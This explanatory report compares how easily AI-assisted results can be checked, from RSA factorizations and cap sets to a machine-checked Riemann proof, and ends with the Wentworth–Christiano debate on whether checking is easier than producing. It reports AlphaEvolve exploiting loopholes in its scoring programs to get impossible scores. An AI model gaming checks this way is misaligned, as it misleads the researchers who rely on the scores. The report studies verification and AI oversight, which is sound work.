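# Why a simple invented result is easier to verify than a long novel proof, and what this means for AI discoveries

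## What does it mean to check a discovery?

Verifying a claimed discovery means deciding whether to accept it. In mathematics, a referee traditionally reads the proof and checks that each line follows. Natural scientists repeat experiments or test predictions. How much work this takes depends heavily on the kind of claim, and the work has become pressing because AI systems now produce results faster than people can check them. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries on the mathematics lists of the preprint server arXiv between January and August 2026, a third more than in the same months of 2025. Their count includes papers cross-listed from other fields, and their evidence that AI caused the rise is circumstantial, though the timing fits. The mathematician Terence Tao expects the backlog to grow. In *Mathematics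 in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that proofs used to be scarce and that mathematicians built their journals and prizes on that assumption.

Two results from the autumn of 2026 lie near opposite ends of the range. On 19 September Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to split RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge to codebreakers, into two 135-digit factors. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a computer does in far less than a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors printed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) end in 919 and 489, the product of 919 and 489 is 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391.

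The other result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, also of Anthropic, released on 20 November after working with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described what was still missing: "At the minute,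 we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

### Truth, validity, novelty and understanding

Buzzard could accept the theorem and still complain because checking can have several aims. A checker may want to know whether a claim is true, whether the argument for it is valid, whether it is new, or whether anyone understands it.

A true claim can have a bad argument behind it. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Its deliberately faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the supposed factorisation gives −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The claim is still true, because the correct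 factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times something that cannot be negative on that range. When a user asked a chatbot to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it produced a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. Lean's acceptance therefore established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong. This problem hardly arises with RSA-896. Nobody has to audit the software that Claude adapted, because no bug in it could make two wrong numbers multiply to RSA-896.

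Novelty determines who gets credit and whether a result adds anything to knowledge, though it has no bearing on whether the result is true. It is hard to check because "nobody has published this before" is a claim about the whole literature, and one forgotten paper can refute it. As Tao notes, AI-written mathematics often omits how a result relates to earlier ones, which leaves the reader to search for them. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, avoids much of this difficulty by using problems that the contributing mathematicians have already solved but whose solutions have never appeared online.

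Understanding is the slowest of the four. In August 2026 Tao warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and within about three months they had one, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People do understand a little of it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas by a group reading the code, divides the argument into fourteen components and traces the difficulty to one hard estimate about sums over primes. This outline is far from a proof that a specialist could teach, but it gives readers a place to begin. The factorization of RSA-896 needs no such explanation, because nobody asks why the number has the factors it has.

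### Certificates, checkers and proofs

A *certificate*, or witness, is an object that comes with a claim and lets a simple procedure confirm it. Weis's two factors are a certificate for the claim that RSA-896 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The *checker* is the person, program or procedure that decides whether to accept the claim. *Soundness* means that a checker never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. Multiplying a proposed pair of factors in full is a sound check. Comparing only the last three digits can catch errors but is not sound, because many wrong pairs also give a product ending in 391. A sound checker can still reject true claims. Even one that rejects every claim is sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a checker useful.

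For most mathematical claims, the nearest thing to a certificate is a proof. An *informal proof* is written in ordinary mathematical prose for people, and it leaves out whatever its author expects them to fill in. A *formal proof* spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, in a logical language that a program can check (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People can in theory write formal proofs by hand, but the proofs have so many steps that in practice people need a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing and checking them. Most mathematicians who use one use Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite.

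A proof assistant is a large piece of software, but its reliability depends on a small part, the *kernel*, which checks each step of a proof. Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that Lean's developers advise users to run independently written checkers as well, because two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Neither the kernel nor these checkers have to find the proof. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, said in the magazine *Asterisk* that a proof assistant checks a proof once it exists, whereas a program that produced a proof from the theorem's statement alone would be doing the creative part.

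### "There is" and "for every"

The contrast between RSA-896 and the Riemann hypothesis comes largely from the logical form of the two claims. "There are two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-896" is an *existence claim*, and anyone who has such a pair can prove it by showing them. "Every non-trivial zero of the zeta function lies on the line" is a *universal claim*, and no collection of examples can establish it, since there are infinitely many zeros. The atlas of the Riemann proof includes a graph of a sum over primes, computed for values up to ten million, and the band the sum must stay within if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis would have been refuted if the curve had left the band, but a curve that stays inside it leaves open what happens beyond ten million.

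Refutation works the other way round, because one counterexample disproves a universal claim and is often very easy to check. Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A few lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and every n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, so setting a, b and c all to 0 disproves the statement. Disproving an existence claim is a universal task, since it requires ruling out every candidate.

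A universal claim may still have a short proof. For example, the square root of 2 is irrational, which means that none of the infinitely many fractions squares to exactly 2. Suppose one did, and write it in lowest terms as a/b. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts a/b being in lowest terms. This argument covers every fraction at once, and a pupil can check it in a minute.

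A claim that something exists can still be hard to check. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, establishes that there is a flow, driven by an outside force, that breaks down in finite time. Confirming this takes a long argument, because the flow has to obey the equations at every point and at every moment before the breakdown. A factorization of RSA-896 is easy to check because it is small and a finite calculation settles whether it is correct.

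### Finding and checking: the class NP

In the early 1970s, computer scientists made the idea of a quick check precise by defining a class of yes-or-no questions called *NP*. A kind of question belongs to NP if every case whose answer is yes has a short certificate that a fixed procedure can check quickly, and the procedure accepts no certificate for a case whose answer is no. If it takes n symbols to write the question down, "short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the certificate and the number of checking steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

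Suppose we have a list of sixty whole numbers and want to know whether some of them add up exactly to a given target. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, more than a billion billion, but anyone given a correct one can check it by adding at most sixty numbers. If no selection works, there may be no comparably short way to prove it. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would do so for every such list. The class NP is defined by short certificates for yes answers only, which reflects the same asymmetry as the one between existence and universal claims.

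The class *P* contains the questions that a procedure can answer quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, since a procedure that can work out the answer doesn't need a certificate to check it. Whether the two classes are the same is the *P versus NP* problem. If they were, certificates that could be checked quickly could also be found quickly, at least by this generous standard of quickness. Most specialists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a proof by Claude that separates VP from VNP, two algebraic relatives of P and NP, but the original problem remains open. The 30 GPU-years spent on RSA-896 don't bear on it either, because they show only how much computing the best available methods need, and a much faster way of factoring on ordinary computers may exist.

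A formal proof can serve as the certificate for a mathematical theorem, but even a short theorem may need a very long proof. Logicians have shown that no computable rule can take a theorem's length and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof.

### What sets the cost

The effort of checking a discovery depends most obviously on how much the checker has to read. Weis's certificate is 270 digits long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's argument would fill about 60,000 pages if written out as prose, and that the figure of 250,000 pages in the original announcement was a joke.

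The size of a result matters less when its parts are independent. A catalogue of a thousand measurements is still useful if one entry is wrong, but a false step in a chain of reasoning removes the support for everything that rests on it. Buzzard reports on Xena that a sign error forced the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. To make this kind of dependence visible, the readers of the Riemann proof checked by machine, as a separate result, that the hypothesis follows *if* the hard estimate about primes is true. Different people can then work on the estimate and on what follows from it, but the conclusion still depends on the estimate.

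How hard a result is to check also depends on its *novelty*, meaning the share of the argument that a qualified reader cannot take from known results and methods. A mathematician who meets a standard inequality in a proof can accept it and read on, and a Lean proof can cite it from Mathlib. Novelty varies with the reader. According to the summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the Riemann argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people know all of that work. AI-written proofs can be even harder to check because they tend to explain trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly, a pattern Tao has observed. The reader then has no hint of where to slow down.

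Finally, some results can be checked by a mechanical test, such as multiplication or a proof assistant's kernel. A computer then does the work, and computing time usually costs far less than months of an expert's attention. People still have to make sure that the test applies to the claim they care about, because a wrong statement can be valid Lean code, as the mis-stated version of Fermat's theorem was.

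### Three meanings of "simple"

This report tests the thesis that a simple invented result is easier to verify than a long novel proof. "Invented" means someone has constructed an object and can produce it, as Weis produced his factors. "Simple" is harder to define because it can mean short to state, short to prove or easy to test.

The Riemann hypothesis is short to state, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of it in Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. Its only known proof is enormous, and testing individual zeros could never have established it. The irrationality of the square root of 2 is short to state and short to prove, but trying out fractions would never settle it. A factorization of RSA-896 is short to state, short to prove, and can be settled by a direct test. Other claims are long even to state.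 When Buzzard wrote in November, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

The word "long" also needs care, because a proof's length doesn't determine how long it takes to check. On the day that Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made public a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, Torres reports, and within about eight hours other readers, using AI models, had pointed to problems in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified 17 million lines in one day.

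## Why can a constructed object be checked quickly?

Someone who claims that 8051 is composite can prove it by writing down 83 and 97. Finding these factors takes some work. If you divide 8051 by each prime in turn, the first 22 leave a remainder and the twenty-third, 83, divides it exactly. It is quicker to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). However the factors were found, the check is one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051. The checker doesn't need to know how the search went or trust whoever did it, so the check works even if the finder guessed the factors, copied them from someone else or lied about the method.

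The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. Checking by long multiplication takes four single-digit multiplications for two 2-digit factors. For two 135-digit factors, the size of RSA-896's, it takes 135², or 18,225, which a computer can do almost instantly. The work of finding the factors grows far faster with every known method for ordinary computers.

### The factoring records of 2026

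On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu announced on X that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number. Cook (2026) reported it the same day in *New RSA number factored*. Lu works for the AI company Cognition and had used its coding agent, Devin, but his post gave almost no details of the method. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, considered whether he had really done it with "good old pencil and paper". The method had no bearing on whether the factors were right. By the next day Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, had entered the larger factor in an online collection of notable primes, with a note that it broke a record dating from February 2020.

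That collection lists only primes. If two numbers multiply to RSA-260, then RSA-260 is composite, but one of the two might still split further. Checking a complete factorization therefore also requires testing that both factors are prime, which can be done quickly.

RSA-896 was factored 16 days later on otherwise idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). It was still the public record on 1 December. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's factorizations, including that of the 895-bit RSA-270, to faster engineering. Programmers had moved the general number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, onto GPUs without any new mathematics. The site estimates that RSA-2048, which is the size that protects much internet traffic, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Checking its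 factors by long multiplication would take only about five times as many steps as checking those of RSA-896.

### A cap set of 512 points

A factorization has two parts, but a certificate can have hundreds and still be easy to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes one such certificate, which was among the first results a language model helped produce on an open problem. It came in 2023 from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looked for large *cap sets*, sets of points with no three in a line.

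FunSearch searched for a short program that constructs a set of points, rather than for the points themselves. A language model wrote many variants of the program, a scoring program ran each one and measured the set it produced, and the best variants went back to the model for further changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that FunSearch evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code at a time and drew millions of samples from its model. A search like this is practical only if scoring each variant takes little computation.

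The points in dimension 8 are strings of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 of them. Three different points lie in a line exactly when, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. (Players of the card game Set look for the same pattern in four positions.) Any two points therefore determine the third point on their line. For example, the line through 01201201 and 02111020 also contains 00021112. In the first position all three digits are 0, in the second they are 1, 2 and 0, and so on.

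A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line. FunSearch found one with 512 points, when the largest known had 496. To check it, a program takes each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of points, works out the third point on their line and looks for it in the set. If the third point is never there, the set is a cap set. This takes a computer a fraction of a second. Finding the set by trying every choice of 512 points from the 6,561 available would not be feasible, because the number of choices has nearly 780 digits. The check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that a larger one is impossible.

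### How 32 points prove a rank

The elliptic curve records of 2026 need a cleverer test. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists look for its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. The line through two rational points meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that point in the x-axis gives another rational point, called the sum of the first two. The *rank* of the curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational points by such additions, not counting *torsion points*, which yield only finitely many points however often one adds them to themselves.

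Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, Claude, working with Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, reached 30 on 20 August 2026 and 31 three days later. By mid-October Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that three such curves were known, after searches covering roughly 10 billion billion curves. All the new curves were found with a technique Elkies devised in 2006, which involves slicing a surface in a particular way, but someone checking a curve can ignore both the surface and the search.

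The certificate for the record fits on one web page. *Rank ≥ 32* (Dujella, 2026) gives the equation y² + xy = x³ − Ax + B, where A and B are very large numbers, followed by 32 points. The checker first confirms that every point satisfies the equation. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The second point has an x ending in 752 and a y ending in 649, so y² + xy ends in 249. A and B end in 413 and 817 respectively, so the right-hand side also ends in 249. A computer does the full calculation exactly. Epoch AI, which had challenged AI systems to find a curve of rank 30, required exact whole numbers or fractions, not decimal approximations.

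The harder part is to show that the points are independent. They are dependent if some combination n₁P₁ + n₂P₂ + … + n₃₂P₃₂, with whole-number coefficients that are not all zero, is a torsion point. Nobody can try every combination, because there are infinitely many. The usual test relies on *heights*, which measure how complicated a point is and are defined in *ECPack.wl* (2026), the manual for a software package. The height of a fraction m/n in lowest terms is the logarithm of the larger of |m| and |n|, so it is roughly proportional to the number of digits. Each time one doubles a point that isn't torsion, the number of digits in its x-coordinate grows about fourfold in the long run. The *canonical height* ĥ(P) measures this growth with a single number. It is zero only for torsion points, and the canonical height of kP, the sum of k copies of P, is k² times that of P.

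From these heights the checker computes a number for each pair of points:

⟨P, Q⟩ = ½ (ĥ(P + Q) − ĥ(P) − ĥ(Q)).

The checker puts the numbers in a square table with one row and one column for each point, then calculates the table's determinant. Suppose there are only two points, and the second is twice the first. If the first has canonical height h, the rows are (h, 2h) and (2h, 4h), and the determinant is h × 4h − 2h × 2h = 0. Any other dependence among the points also makes the rows dependent, so the determinant is again zero. A nonzero determinant therefore rules out every possible dependence at once, even though there are infinitely many.

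For one of the rank-31 curves, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists 31 points and gives a determinant of about 5.5 × 10³⁹. The determinant is computed from heights, which are decimals that a computer has to round, so the checker must make sure that rounding did not turn a true zero into the reported value. This is rarely a concern when the value is so large. The number theorist John Cremona describes a way to avoid decimals (Cremona (2025), in *Seeking help verifying possible unlisted j-invariant with rank 3*). His program builds a table of zeros and ones from the points, and if the rows of the table are independent, so are the points. If the points are dependent, the heights can be used to find the relation between them, but his program doesn't find it. In some settings the heights are exact. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) computes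 a determinant of exactly 948, which proves that 17 solutions are independent on a surface of the kind used in these searches.

The 32 points show that the rank is at least 32. In October, the claim that it is exactly 32 still depended on two conjectures, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted when announcing the curve.

### Checking a method that must always work

A finite calculation can sometimes check an object that has to work for infinitely many inputs. One example is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. The top right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, where the a's and b's are entries of the two matrices. Strassen's method adds two of its seven products, a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and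 (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Expanding the brackets gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel whatever the entries are, which leaves the right answer. The method saves a multiplication by using the same products again in other entries.

For 4 × 4 matrices, the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, found a scheme with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. To check it, one again expands the brackets. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 256 possible products of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. Each of the 16 entries in the answer must contain the right four products once each, and the other 252 must cancel. There are therefore 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients to compare, each a sum of at most 48 terms. If they all match, the scheme works for every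 pair of 4 × 4 matrices, because its formulas are algebraically identical to the ordinary ones.

### The attack on HAWK

A claim to have broken a digital signature scheme can also come with a certificate. A digital signature lets anyone with the public key confirm that the holder of the matching secret key signed a message. Someone who says they can forge signatures can produce one, and anyone can check it with the scheme's own verification program.

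The attack on HAWK was a less direct case. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had come through two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, where 128 bits means the best known attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving that to 64 bits would reduce the number of steps to about 2⁶⁴, the square root of the original number.

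Part of such a claim is easy to test. If the attack recovers the secret key of a scaled-down version of a scheme, anyone can confirm that the key is right. But the amount of computation needed to attack a full-size key is an estimate, and experts have to follow the reasoning behind it. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to Ivezic. Their withdrawal is good evidence that the attack is sound, since they knew the scheme well and had every reason to look for a mistake.

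### When the test is wrong

A checker can ignore where an object came from only if the test is right. The tests for factors and cap sets use whole numbers and a few lines of code, which leaves little room for error. Many other mathematical objects are harder to test because they involve functions or distances, which a program often has to approximate. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. AlphaEvolve works much like FunSearch. A language model proposes programs, and a scoring program, usually written by the user, rates what they produce. The researchers describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

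The first problem tried with AlphaEvolve was to find a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift between 0 and 1, compared with the square of the total area under f. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. The scoring program estimated the areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always eventually found a highly irregular one that made the estimate wrong and received an impossibly high score. To see how this can happen, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 100 fixed points. A curve that is zero except for a very narrow spike at each of those points will seem to have a large area, although its true area is almost zero.

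The authors did not rerun the problem, but they say they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed length. The area under a step function is a finite sum, so a program cannot miss a spike between sample points. As the shift varies, the overlap changes linearly between whole numbers of steps, so a program can find the smallest overlap by checking only those shifts. AlphaEvolve had used step functions to improve the bounds on several related problems. One of its constructions had 50,000 steps and was too irregular to plot clearly, but a program could score it in the same way as a function with ten steps.

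Other loopholes arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program tested it only at selected points. For example, the expression (x − 0.5)² − 0.01 is positive at every whole number but negative between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing more closely spaced points narrows the gaps, and for one problem about polynomials the researchers rechecked the final constructions on a finer grid. Rounding can also let false solutions through. For another problem, the researchers compared a fast scoring program that used rounded decimals, which they call "leaky", with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Scores that depended on answers from cheap language models could also be exploited.

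Such weaknesses are much more serious in an automated search than with a human author. A mathematician who proposes a function in good faith is unlikely to choose one that the integration routine evaluates incorrectly. AlphaEvolve tries thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that score highest, so if false solutions can outscore real ones, it will tend to find them even though no one intends to deceive.

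Sometimes a theorem guarantees that if an approximate object passes a numerical test, an exact one exists. The *kissing number* in dimension 11 is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593. To check an arrangement of 593 spheres, a program measures the distances between all 175,528 pairs of centres. The coordinates are rounded, so tiny overlaps can remain. If the total overlap is below roughly 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument guarantees that an exact arrangement exists nearby. The researchers had no such guarantee for *spherical designs*, which are sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average as it does over the whole sphere. They accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸ and describe the results as high-precision candidates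 that still need a rigorous check.

A surprising score sometimes comes from the researchers' mistake rather than a fault in the program. In a problem about polynomials, researchers expected AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples to every inequality of a certain form outside a region they had worked out. It found none for some inequalities just outside the region. The researchers investigated and realised that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. The true region was larger than they had thought, and another mathematician later proved the two new inequalities that the experiment suggested.

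A correct test can also cover fewer cases than the claim. In one problem, the researchers wanted a recipe for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, over finite number systems, one for each prime p. The scoring program ran each recipe on many large primes. The researchers needed proofs to cover the other primes, and another Google system, Deep Think, wrote them. In dimension 3, they could compare Deep Think's formula with the actual sizes of the sets, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated one proof into Lean. In dimension 4, the proof used elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

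## When is a short result still hard to check?

A very short result can still make a claim about more cases than anyone can examine, as claims that something is the best possible often do. Schur numbers are an example small enough to work through. The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with k colours so that no two numbers of one colour add up to a number of that colour. The two numbers may be equal, so 1 and 2 need different colours because 1 + 1 = 2.

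With two colours, making 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue avoids any solution to a + b = c in a single colour, which proves that S(2) is at least 4. It doesn't prove that S(2) is at most 4, because some other colouring might reach 5. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) rules this out in a few steps. We can call the colour of 1 red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. This leaves no colour for 5, since 1 + 4 = 5 rules out red and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out blue.

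With five colours, the result is only a three-digit number, but its upper limit is much harder to prove than its lower one. A computer can find a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute, and anyone can check it by adding pairs. To show that no colouring reaches 161, Heule had to exclude 5¹⁶¹ possibilities, a number with 113 digits. He wrote a logical formula that could be satisfied only if such a colouring existed, split it into millions of easier cases and used programs to refute them all. This took more than 14 years of processor time and produced a proof of two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Checking the proof took another 36 processor-years, longer than finding it.

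For six colours, only the lower limit has improved recently. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (Chen, Zhu and Long, 2026) gives a colouring of the numbers up to 537, one more than the record set in 2000. A program can check it by computing the 26,655 sums of two numbers of the same colour. The search found 131 essentially different colourings of this length, but none helps to decide whether 538 is possible. A general formula from 1973, which Heule cites, shows only that S(6) is at most 1,927.

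The evidence for an impossibility can be hard even to publish. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) considers 26 points, with every pair joined by a line in one of five colours. It shows that, however the lines are coloured, there are always six points whose connecting lines use at most four of the colours. The files that prove this were too large for the supplement, so the paper provides short digital fingerprints instead. Readers who regenerate the files can use the fingerprints to confirm that they have the same ones.

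### Rank at least 32 and rank exactly 32

The 32 independent points listed for the record elliptic curve show that its rank is at least 32. There might be a 33rd independent point, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. According to *Prime values of linear forms and a quadratic form* (2026), the main difficulty in going from "at least" to "exactly" is proving the upper bound.

Mathematicians can often find an upper bound on the rank of a small curve. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) gives the example y² = x³ − 2, which has rank exactly 1 and whose rational points all come from (3, 5). The usual method, descent, puts two rational points in the same class if they differ by twice a rational point. A curve of rank r without torsion points has 2ʳ classes. Descent matches each class with a different entry in a finite list,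 so if the list has 2ˢ entries, the rank is at most s.

The list becomes very hard to compute when the numbers in the equation are large. Klagsbrun, Sherman and Weigandt showed that Elkies's 2006 curve has rank exactly 28, but only by assuming the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, according to *On the Existence of Hyperelliptic Curves over Q(T) with Certain Jacobian Ranks* (2026). That hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider range of functions, called L-functions. For the curve of rank at least 32, the argument that Costa and Lozano-Robledo credit to Hackfort also assumes the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which lets mathematicians determine a curve's rank from its L-function.

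*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the proof Alpöge released in November covers only one family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Nine days later, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to several more families. The L-function of the record curve belongs to none of them, so "exactly 32" still depends on both assumptions.

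### Programs that must work on every input

A short program can also be hard to check because it has to work for an enormous number of inputs. Suppose a one-line program averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, on a machine that can store numbers up to 2,147,483,647. It works for 4 and 10, but if both inputs are 2 billion, their sum is too large to store and the answer may be wrong. There are about 4.6 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 146 years.

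An attacker needs one input that breaks a program, whereas a defender has to make sure that there is none. The blog post *The verification asymmetry* (2026) applies this contrast to AI in computer security. Its example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years until an Anthropic model found it in April 2026. The defender's claim can sometimes be checked, although the post describes it as uncheckable. For example, adding half the difference to the smaller number repairs the averaging program. A single argument then covers every pair of numbers, because each intermediate result lies between zero and the larger number and therefore fits.

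Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some researchers have used the theorem to argue that no one could show a superintelligent AI system to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also choose to write programs they know how to reason about, and they have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

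### Wentworth and Christiano on checking and producing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar case to dispute the common belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that this belief comes from problems in NP, whose answers are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is the task of producing a program that *halts*, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

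Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that people get the intuition from everyday work, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program that may or may not halt can ask for one that obviously does.

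Wentworth answered that borderline cases were only part of the difficulty, because a checker has to handle every possible input, including inputs an adversary chose to deceive it. He argued that reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if writers faced the same penalty for making errors, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching a bad result would be enough for delegating work to AI.

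They agree on a lot. Christiano accepts that it is much harder to confirm that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because the defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Neither disputes that checking gets easier when the author has to supply evidence. Another commenter gives the example of a product of two large primes, which is easy to make but hard to recognise as such unless the author includes the primes.

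Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether checkers will notice when they need more evidence. Christiano proposed having other AI systems look for hidden flaws, since a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Debate protocols rely on the same idea. He looked at entries to a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when shown it. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that remained hard to confirm after someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano suggested measuring how long flaws take to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack.

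Christiano's suggestion would help establish how often real flaws are hard to recognise. It would help less with the universal claim because, as another commenter observed, fixing every problem that an AI system reports doesn't show that no problems remain. An argument that covers all the inputs would show this, as the average program illustrates.

Wentworth extends the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that most real problems lie outside NP. For example, he cannot write down a test for whether a fridge is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a proof would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. This difficulty differs from the one in the halting example, where the question is precise. One commenter objected that checking a complex object can be difficult but still easier than making one of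 the same complexity. That weaker claim is enough for some kinds of delegation, but it offers little reassurance where a single missed flaw would be disastrous.

### Why no formula can limit the length of a proof

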